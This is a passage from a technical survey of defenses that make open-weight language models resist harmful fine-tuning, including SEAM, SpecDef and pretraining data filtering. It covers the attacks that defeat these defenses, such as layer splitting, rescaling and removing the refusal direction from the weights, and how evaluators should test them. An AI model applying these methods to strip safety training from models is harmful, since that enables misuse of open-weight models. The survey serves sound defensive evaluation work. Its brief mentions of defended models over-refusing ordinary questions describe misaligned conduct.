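Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains the activations on harmful text to be orthogonal to those of the original model. Its loss on such text is the cosine similarity between the two, cut off at zero:

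$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\text{ref}}(x))\big)$$

A retain term keeps activations on harmless text where they were.

Requiring the new activation to be orthogonal to the original is a weaker condition than requiring it to be noise. Suppose the activation has two coordinates and the defense turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The new vector is always orthogonal to the old one, so the loss is zero, but the change loses no information and a 2×2 matrix can reverse it. Real training may not find such a simple rotation, but the loss gives little reason to expect slow relearning, except that the upper layers no longer get the input they were trained to use. The method's designers were mainly trying to stop jailbreak prompts.

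Latent adversarial training makes the model practice under interference. An inner search looks for the change $\delta$ to the activations that does most to produce unsafe behavior, and the outer loop trains the model to behave safely anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\text{safe}}\big(h_\theta(x) + \delta\big)$$

Early fine-tuning steps also shift the activations a little. If the model stays safe under every shift smaller than $\epsilon$, an attacker has to train until the shift exceeds $\epsilon$, but nothing prevents the attacker from doing so. ReFAT, one of the defenses that Hossain and colleagues attacked, is related but narrower. It simulates only the removal of the internal direction on which refusals depend.

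Vaccine applies the same idea to online fine-tuning services. It trains the model to keep giving safe answers when its internal embeddings shift as they would during harmful fine-tuning. This helps only when a small share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school math problems mixed with harmful examples. When 5% of the data was harmful, Vaccine cut the share of harmful answers from 10.7% to 7.2%. At 25%, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 29.3% of the time, slightly more than the undefended model's 27.9%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same weakness across this family of defenses.

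### Shrinking or reversing the gradient

Booster's penalty on any fall in the harmful loss $L_H$ after one simulated step is meant to make the attacker's first step unproductive. If the simulated step has a small length $\rho$ and follows the gradient $g$ of the harmful loss, then

$$L_H(\theta) - L_H\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert g \rVert$$

so a penalty on the fall is in effect a penalty on the size of the gradient. The attacker starts on a plateau, as from the flat start in the two-weight example, and can respond with a higher learning rate or more steps. In the mixed-data test, Booster held harmful answers to 1.8% with 5% harmful data, but the figure rose to 13.5% with 25%.

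SEAM leaves the attacker a usable gradient, but following it damages the model. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that earlier defenses make an attack harder but still let the gradient lead to the attacker's goal. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues defend their own collapse method similarly, arguing that a model that can adapt to anything can soon relearn what unlearning suppressed.

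Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on ordinary data. An attacker's step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss to approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert g_a \rVert\,\lVert g_b \rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step does no harm to ordinary performance. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the step does as much damage as a small step of that length can. SEAM therefore trains the cosine downward:

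$$L_{\text{SEAM}} = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so an attack needs more steps to lower it and does more damage to the model in the process. The term $L_{\text{up}}$ trains refusals to the same harmful prompts and preserves the model's usefulness. When Wang and colleagues removed $L_{\text{up}}$, general ability fell close to the level of guessing even before any attack. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely intact.

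Training on the cosine between two gradients requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model. SEAM estimates them by changing the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and taking the difference. A step size of 0.001 worked, but step sizes of 0.000001 or of 0.01 and above either damaged the released model or weakened the trap.

### What a self-damaging model shows an evaluator

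In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. The table gives a harmfulness score and the average score on four general tests, both in percent.

| Attack learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, general | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
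| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

SEAM's harmfulness scores drop to zero under harder training because the model is breaking down and can no longer write an informative answer to anything, as its general score shows. An evaluator who looked only at the harmfulness column might conclude that harder training makes the model safer. Once the model has broken down, the target score doesn't measure what it knew before the attack.

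Careless training can also damage an ordinary model, so a drop in its general score does not by itself prove that a defense is present. In SEAM's case, the undefended model lost less than three points under the same attacks, which rules out the training recipe as the cause. SEAM models also learned harmless tasks almost as well as undefended ones, scoring within two points of them on classifying movie reviews, classifying news stories and school math. Damage that appears only when the training data covers the target subject is a good sign of a self-damaging defense.

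Gentle attacks give more misleading results, because a defended model could score the same as one that had never learned the harmful behavior. In another test, harmful examples made up a fifth of otherwise ordinary training data. The undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 76.6%, while the SEAM model scored 9.5% and kept its general ability at 50.8%.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the first attack in the table, at $2\times10^{-5}$, narrowly succeeded, although they present the experiment as evidence that SEAM holds up on unseen kinds of harm.

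### Making training converge slowly

Another group of defenses tries to control how many steps the attacker needs. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, work out the theory for a simple case. The attacker freezes the model's feature extractor $\theta$ and trains only a linear layer $w$ on top of it, with a squared loss. The curvature is then given by the matrix

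$$H = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

where $X$ contains the attacker's data. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of $H$, gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate satisfies

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best linear layer. To guarantee that the squared distance falls by 99%, this bound needs about 460 steps when $\kappa$ is 100 and about 46,000 when it is 10,000. The defense trains $\theta$ to raise $\kappa$ for the harmful task and lower it for a harmless one, while keeping the model accurate on the harmless task.

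This is not always possible, because both tasks use the same $\theta$. If the two datasets vary most and least along the same directions, no choice of $\theta$ can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible. This could be a problem for dual-use subjects, where harmful and harmless texts look much alike. When car recognition stood in for the harmful task, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for one network but rose from 81.8% to 82.8% for another. Anyone with open weights can also unfreeze the feature extractor, a case the theory does not cover.

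Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to language models with a method called BECON. It estimates the extremes of curvature with little compute, using the gradients of small batches, and adds a plateau penalty like Booster's. In the math test with 20% harmful data, the curvature terms alone reduced harmful answers only from 23.9% to 20.1%. The plateau penalty alone reduced them to 10.4%, and the two together reduced them to 3.7%.

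The theory behind BECON assumes a bowl-shaped loss and full-batch gradient descent, neither of which holds for a real language model. In attacks that used only harmful data, 1% of the BECON model's answers were harmful after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

### What control of convergence cannot achieve

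In their 2026 paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues build a much more extreme defense, SpecDef, and then prove how to defeat it. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. SpecDef takes a matrix $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, multiplies its largest singular values by a factor such as 10,000 to get $\tilde\Sigma$, and adds a second layer that cancels the change:

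$$W = \big(U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top\big)\big(U \tilde\Sigma V^\top\big)$$

The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature rises as the matrix is stretched, by an amount that depends on how well the neighboring matrices line up with it. The higher curvature forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to register numerically, so enough stretching leaves the attacker with no usable rate.

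Rosati and colleagues applied their defense, SpecDef, by stretching five layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by a factor of 10,000. Fine-tuning on biology then made the model diverge within about a dozen steps at each of five learning rates. Before fine-tuning, the defense changed benchmark scores by at most one point, even with a factor of a billion. However, SpecDef blocks training on every subject, including harmless ones, so it is useless for a model that people want to adapt and easy for an evaluator to recognize.

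An attacker who spots the paired layers can multiply them back together. The main theorem covers a more general attack, which splits each stretched layer into several milder ones. In a network with $n$ layers whose largest singular value is $M$, adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers brings that value down to $M^{1/k}$. A layer that stretches by a million, for instance, becomes three layers that each stretch by 100. If training can tolerate a stretch of $m$, the attacker needs

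$$k \ge \frac{\log M}{\log m}$$

The defender can easily square $M$, but the attacker then only has to double $k$. In practice, adding three layers restored learning after one layer had been stretched by a factor of a billion. The attacker had to add more when every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters was stretched. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required making the model about four times larger, and undoing a factor of 10 million required making it about ten times larger.

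A companion theorem explains why the attack applies so widely. It assumes bounded inputs and nonlinear components with bounded slope and curvature, which is roughly true of standard models. Under those conditions, a defender can raise curvature without limit and leave the outputs unchanged only by changing the weight matrices, which the attack repairs.

Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any defense that works by lengthening harmful training. This step is less secure because it relies on arguments that the alternatives are impractical. They argue, for example, that bad local minima that would trap an attacker are rare and hard to find, and that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. The result does not apply to a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, as after data filtering, because restoring the speed of training does not restore missing facts.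 It also does not clearly apply to SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model rather than take longer.

### Assumed attackers and costs

These defenses protect against different attackers, so their performance losses are only loosely comparable. The table below gives the losses in percentage points, measured before any attack unless marked otherwise.

| Defense | Attack it was built for | Reported cost |
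|---|---|---|
| RMU | Prompts | Small on MMLU |
| RepNoise | Fine-tuning on harmful data similar to the defender's | None, according to its designers |
| Vaccine | A fine-tuning service with some harmful data | Up to 3 points on the customer's own task after fine-tuning |
| Booster | A fine-tuning service with some harmful data | Under 1 point on the customer's own task after fine-tuning |
| SEAM | Supervised fine-tuning with full access to the weights | 0.8 points on average over four general tests |
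| BECON | Fine-tuning with a limited number of steps | 0.5 points on MMLU, 4.6 on science questions |
| SpecDef | Fine-tuning by someone who does not try to undo the defense | At most about 1 point, but harmless fine-tuning fails too |

Circuit breaking, like RMU, was designed to defend against adversarial prompts rather than fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training assumes a limit on how far an attacker can shift the model's activations, but fine-tuning has no such limit.

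Most of these performance losses are far smaller than TAR's average loss of 10.6 points, but the defenses' designers largely chose the tests used to measure them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, assume that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and removed the difference from its weight matrices, which requires no training. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, choosing the best of 96 versions of this edit for each prompt raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73%.

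## Removing knowledge from the pretraining data

The defenses covered so far start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer who controls pretraining can instead delete that material from the text before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dual-use biology in *Deep Ignorance* and released the resulting models, which other researchers have since attacked.

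### A keyword list and a classifier

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, and a term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from such papers rather than from general biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. This check takes almost no compute because it is a simple text search.

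On a mixed test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage, a small text classifier, keeps some of these from being deleted. It scores each flagged document, and the filter deletes the document only if some part of it has more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. The expert-labeled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear online in other forms, so the researchers also had a model rewrite the examples as lectures, exams and articles. Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

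O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The strong filter deletes everything the blocklist flags. The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second. The table gives scores in percent, and guessing would score 25% on each test.

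| Model | Documents removed in each phase | WMDP-Bio, hard-to-guess questions | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 8.42%, 9.36% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, 4.96% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The two WMDP-Bio columns use the versions that O'Brien and colleagues made to limit guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% on the full test when shown only the answer options. The first version leaves out the 405 questions that all three got right this way. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those questions and 43% on the rest. In the second version, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

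Filtering removed all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but at most half of it when they were shown. The remaining advantage could come from skill at multiple-choice tests or from biology that the model worked out from permitted text. Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the low scores, because extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by only about two points each.

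The unfiltered model did not have much knowledge to remove. It scored 53% on the full test, while a Llama model of similar size scored 72%.

### Attacks on the filtered models

The main attack trained each model on two passes through the forget set, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. None of the ten earlier papers that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed had used more than 3,000 steps. The team also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as these unfiltered models.

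The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with hazardous biology, soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

The researchers attacked the model's activations by searching for a single disturbance that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested it on other questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models when the answer options were shown, but not when they were hidden, so the disturbance may mostly have improved the model's guessing. Circuit breaking protected better than filtering against this attack on multiple-choice questions, and also against prompts containing 16 solved examples. Combining the two defenses gave the best protection overall.

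The fine-tuning attack was long but not very thorough. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA, all with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Because LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, at least one pair of runs was probably much weaker than it could have been. O'Brien and colleagues also report the average of the four runs rather than the best. They acknowledge that other attacks could recover more knowledge.

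### Teaching and uncovering

An attacker who fine-tunes a suppressed model only has to uncover what the weights already contain. With a filtered model, the attacker has to teach it the subject. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal helps to make the difference exact. Let $Y$ again be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the released weights and $A$ the attacker's data. The fine-tuned weights $\theta'$ can depend on $Y$ only through $\theta$ and $A$, so

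$$I(\theta';\, Y) \le I(\theta, A;\, Y)$$

If the filter removed every trace of the answer and the attacker's data doesn't reveal it either, the right-hand side is zero, so no learning rate or number of steps can recover the answer. In a suppressed model, $\theta$ still contains the answer, so training on an unrelated subject may bring it back. This would explain why training on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

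Filtering therefore does not provide resistance in TAR's sense, where the aim is to make training on hazardous text fail. It leaves the training process unchanged, so it protects the model only by requiring the attacker to find the right text and train on enough of it.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's performance back to its training data, includes an example of such teaching. Its developers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the forget set. They then deleted the 10% of tokens that the software rated most helpful for the biosecurity questions and repeated the fine-tuning. The loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted a random 10%. This is consistent with the model learning particular facts from particular passages.

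### Documents in the prompt and false documents

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without training, by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly because that defense disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from.

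No defense or combination of defenses in the study held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That is less reassuring for tasks that require combining many documents or applying them to a new problem, which the study's questions did not test.

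The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods, in addition to removing knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the forget set in two ways, once with errors that a layperson would not notice and once as near-nonsense full of school-level cell biology. Adding these documents to the second training phase slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but otherwise did not help, and it often raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-flavored text made the model better at guessing, and that documents rewritten one at a time did not give it a coherent set of false beliefs.

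### The price of relearning

A model that resists 305 million tokens of fine-tuning has withstood only about 0.06% of the number of tokens used in pretraining (550 billion). In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor, and that reversing the filter would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

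O'Brien and colleagues accept that more fine-tuning steps would cost an attacker little, but argue that data will be the main obstacle. As evidence, they note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the questions, and the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the text alone should cost an attacker much less. Text about truly dangerous work could be harder to get.

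Filtering gave little protection in protein models, whose training data is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 for the largest model.

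In experiments, small language models recovered the removed knowledge even faster. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. A filtered model with about a billion parameters then needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

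This is consistent with the result for 6.9 billion parameters, because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP questions test knowledge of specific facts. The low figure shows how much an estimate of resistance depends on what the fine-tuning has to restore.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to increase the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to catch up. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted medical text. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as before, while the 113-million-parameter model needed only three times as many. Reversing the training step worked better than six alternatives, including the entropy objective that TAR uses. But 2.09 million tokens is still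 only 0.01% of the amount used to pretrain the billion-parameter model.

### Larger models and missed documents

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject grows with model size, at least before any attack. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared deleting whole medical documents with hiding only the medical tokens inside them, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the normal training computation, and as well as the largest token-filtered model with less than a 7,000th. Both gaps grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and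 code in the programming language Lisp.

The effect of model size on resistance to fine-tuning is less clear. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models recovered after fine-tuning on a smaller share of their pretraining tokens, but in the protein models the share rose with size. Rathi and Radford also found that document filtering had a much smaller advantage over unlearning than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many.

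Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabeled, so the filter missed much of what it should have removed. The filtered model then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. Their alternative method, which steers hazardous text into separate parts of the network that the developer deletes before release, lowered this to 60%. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter threshold can also compensate for a poor classifier, but it deletes more harmless text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

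### Is the resistance an accident of scaling?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models may have little to do with missing knowledge. A language model's attention layers multiply pairs of internal vectors. Scaling one vector in each pair up and the other down by the same factor leaves the products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged, but it changes the gradients, as in the two-weight example.

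After rescaling and 293 steps of training on WMDP-Bio questions, the strongly filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model got 68.9% and the filtered model got 58.5%. Rescaling the unfiltered model unfavorably made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account.

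Missing information does not guarantee slow learning. The two-weight model released at $(1, 0)$ contains no information about the attacker's target, yet with a learning rate of 1 it reaches any target in a single step. A gap in learning speed under one attack is therefore poor evidence of how much a filter removed.

Filtering may still help despite this result. Accuracy on the training questions measures how fast a model memorizes answers the attacker supplied. On questions outside the training data, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, but this difference is uncertain because each model had only three runs, with a spread of several points. The comparison also chose the best scaling only for the filtered model, while an attacker could do so for both. Rescaling doesn't weaken the information argument either, since it cannot add a fact that is missing from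 both the weights and the attacker's data.

### Facts, skills and propensities

Filtering seems to work much less well against a propensity, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering suits precise facts that come from a few documents. A model doesn't need such facts to comply with a request or write something toxic.

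A developer might want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

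Filtering has had mixed results even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when it removes a whole field, and they cite failures on narrower topics. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, but developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why one fails.

Removing data is least certain to work for skills, because a model can practice a skill on permitted material. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model to predict the effects of mutations, using only data on non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original shortfall on viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of viral tests. Hacking raises the same difficulty, since defending a computer system takes largely the same code and techniques as attacking one. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and Roland and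 colleagues warn that abilities that overlap so much may be impossible to separate.

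## Testing whether a defense holds

Most of the evidence that defenses resist fine-tuning comes from their designers, who choose the attacks, decide how long to run them and often report an average. An outside evaluator has to check whether the result holds when someone else makes those choices. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, since a defense that fails a second run of its designers' own attack needs no elaborate testing.

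### Repeating the published attack

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance. The training software usually shuffles the examples into an order set by a random seed, and different orders lead to different weights. A single run therefore gives only one of a range of possible results.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text toward noise. For RepNoise, they used the designers' released model, code, data and settings. The original code never shuffled the data, so every run gave the same result, which the team reproduced. They then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

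A later evaluation repeated three attacks on TAR's biosecurity model five times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. The best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%.

The original figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so the designers had reported one draw from that range. The software fault that replaced TAR's random seeds probably kept them from seeing much of the variation. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best model, so the highest score matters more than a typical one.

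Repeating the original attack also checks the evaluator's own setup. If an evaluator can't reproduce the published figure under the published conditions, a later failure of the defense could be due to a bug or the wrong model file. Some defenses fail even under the original attack. Hossain and colleagues tested RSN-Tune, which retrains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests, and found no sign that it kept models safer after harmless fine-tuning, even with the designers' own code.

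### Changing the training software and schedule

Papers leave out many details of an attack that affect its result. Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise with two training programs, one written by RepNoise's designers and a widely used one from Hugging Face. Both used the same model, data and main settings and differed only in small ways, such as which tokens counted toward the loss. The Hugging Face program gave more consistent results and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as undefended Llama 2. It also made the attacks on TAR more reliable.

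TAR's resistance turned out to depend heavily on how the attack starts. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises steadily over the first $k$ steps:

$$\eta_t = \eta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{k}\right)$$

One of the original attacks raised the learning rate to $2\times10^{-5}$ over 30 warm-up steps and then kept it constant. Its results varied widely from run to run, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually for the rest of the run, and this version succeeded consistently. By the formula, its first step uses a rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, a hundred times lower than in an attack without warm-up.

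To find out why this helped, they plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during each attack. In the less reliable attacks, the gradient was enormous in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect these steps changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. With the longer warm-up, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

The steep start in the two-weight example fails in the same way. TAR's training would favor such a starting point because it rewards weights from which a simulated attack ends in uniform, useless predictions. An attack that breaks the model can easily produce such predictions. The explanation also fits the designers' own tests, in which an attack at a tenth of the usual learning rate raised the score to about 60%.

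An evaluator should look at the loss curve of any attack that fails. If the loss jumps at the start and stays high, the attack probably damaged the model, and the evaluator can't infer from the low test score what gentler training could recover. If the loss on hazardous text falls smoothly but the test score stays near chance, the model is at least learning from the training, and the evaluator has better reason to think that it lacks the knowledge.

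### Changing the data and the prompt

Fine-tuning on unrelated data quickly tests whether a defense removed anything, because it can only bring back what is still in the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set, and its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. The RepNoise model went back to answering many harmful requests after training on only 100 harmless examples.

The RepNoise result is hard to explain any other way, since 100 harmless examples could hardly have taught the model to write harmful answers. For TAR, the conclusion holds only if the retain set contains no hazardous biology. The retain set for the first TAR models did contain some, so an evaluator who repeats this test should check the data first.

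The format of the test questions can also affect the score. Evaluators usually give a model WMDP questions as plain text and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The first TAR biosecurity model scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. The model tended to write out an answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had human readers and GPT-4o match each answer to an option. The model scored above 45% whether humans or GPT-4o did the matching, without any fine-tuning.

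The second TAR model, which the designers had trained on cleaned data, did not have this weakness. But the first shows that a defense can stop a model from producing the right letter without removing its knowledge of the answer. Trying a few prompt formats takes minutes, so it is worth doing before any training.

### Training for longer

An attack that fails after 500 steps may succeed after 5,000. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by running the same attack for longer, without tailoring it to each defense. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training.

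All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model, with an average rise of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that TamperBench also uses. Even a weak attack could cause a small rise, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score.

Some defenses held up better than others. VAA, which trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, kept harmfulness low at every checkpoint on one of the four models. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so the attacker got a less useful model. Zloczower and colleagues implemented the defenses themselves and adapted one from unlearning to refusal, so that defense's designers could object that a better version would have resisted longer.

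A useful check comes from older research on attacks against machine learning systems. The evaluator plots the attack's success rate against the number of steps and confirms that doubling the steps does not increase the success rate. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the final score reflects when the evaluator stopped as much as how well the model resists.

### Measuring side effects

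A defense can pass all the tests above by damaging the model. TAR's designers reported a moderate loss of general accuracy on MMLU. Qi and colleagues measured many more abilities in the second TAR biosecurity model before attacking it. The figures below are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is scored on a ten-point scale.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
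| GSM8K, school math | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH, harder math | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH, reasoning | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench, conversation | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

MMLU scores did not show most of the damage because the test only requires choosing among four letters. Solving a GSM8K problem takes several steps of coherent text, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. The biology defense also made the model more likely to answer other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training weakened its tendency to refuse.

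The damage was especially bad close to the forbidden subject. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the TAR model often gave garbled answers. They measured this with perplexity, which shows how unpredictable one model's text is to another. If GPT-2, an early language model, gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th of $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big)$$

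The answers' average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the TAR model trained with the cleaned retain set. A perplexity of 16.4 means that GPT-2 was about as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. So the cleaned retain set that closed the prompting loophole also made the model much worse at ordinary biology.

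Designers can miss such side effects when they measure only what their method was meant to preserve. Hossain and colleagues built their own version of T-Vaccine, a relative of Vaccine, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell from about 40% to 8%. The model refused harmless questions or copied worked examples from the prompt. T-Vaccine's designers had tested general ability only after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, so they would not have noticed this drop. Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model, to a larger Llama model than its designers had used for their main tests of general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 63%, whereas the designers had reported an average loss of 0.8 points across four tests.

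Evaluators can't run every test after every attack, so they need to know which tests can stand in for others. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding also fell in at least 79% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, did not follow this pattern. Evaluators worried about biological weapons should therefore measure those skills separately.

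### Combining safety and ability in one score

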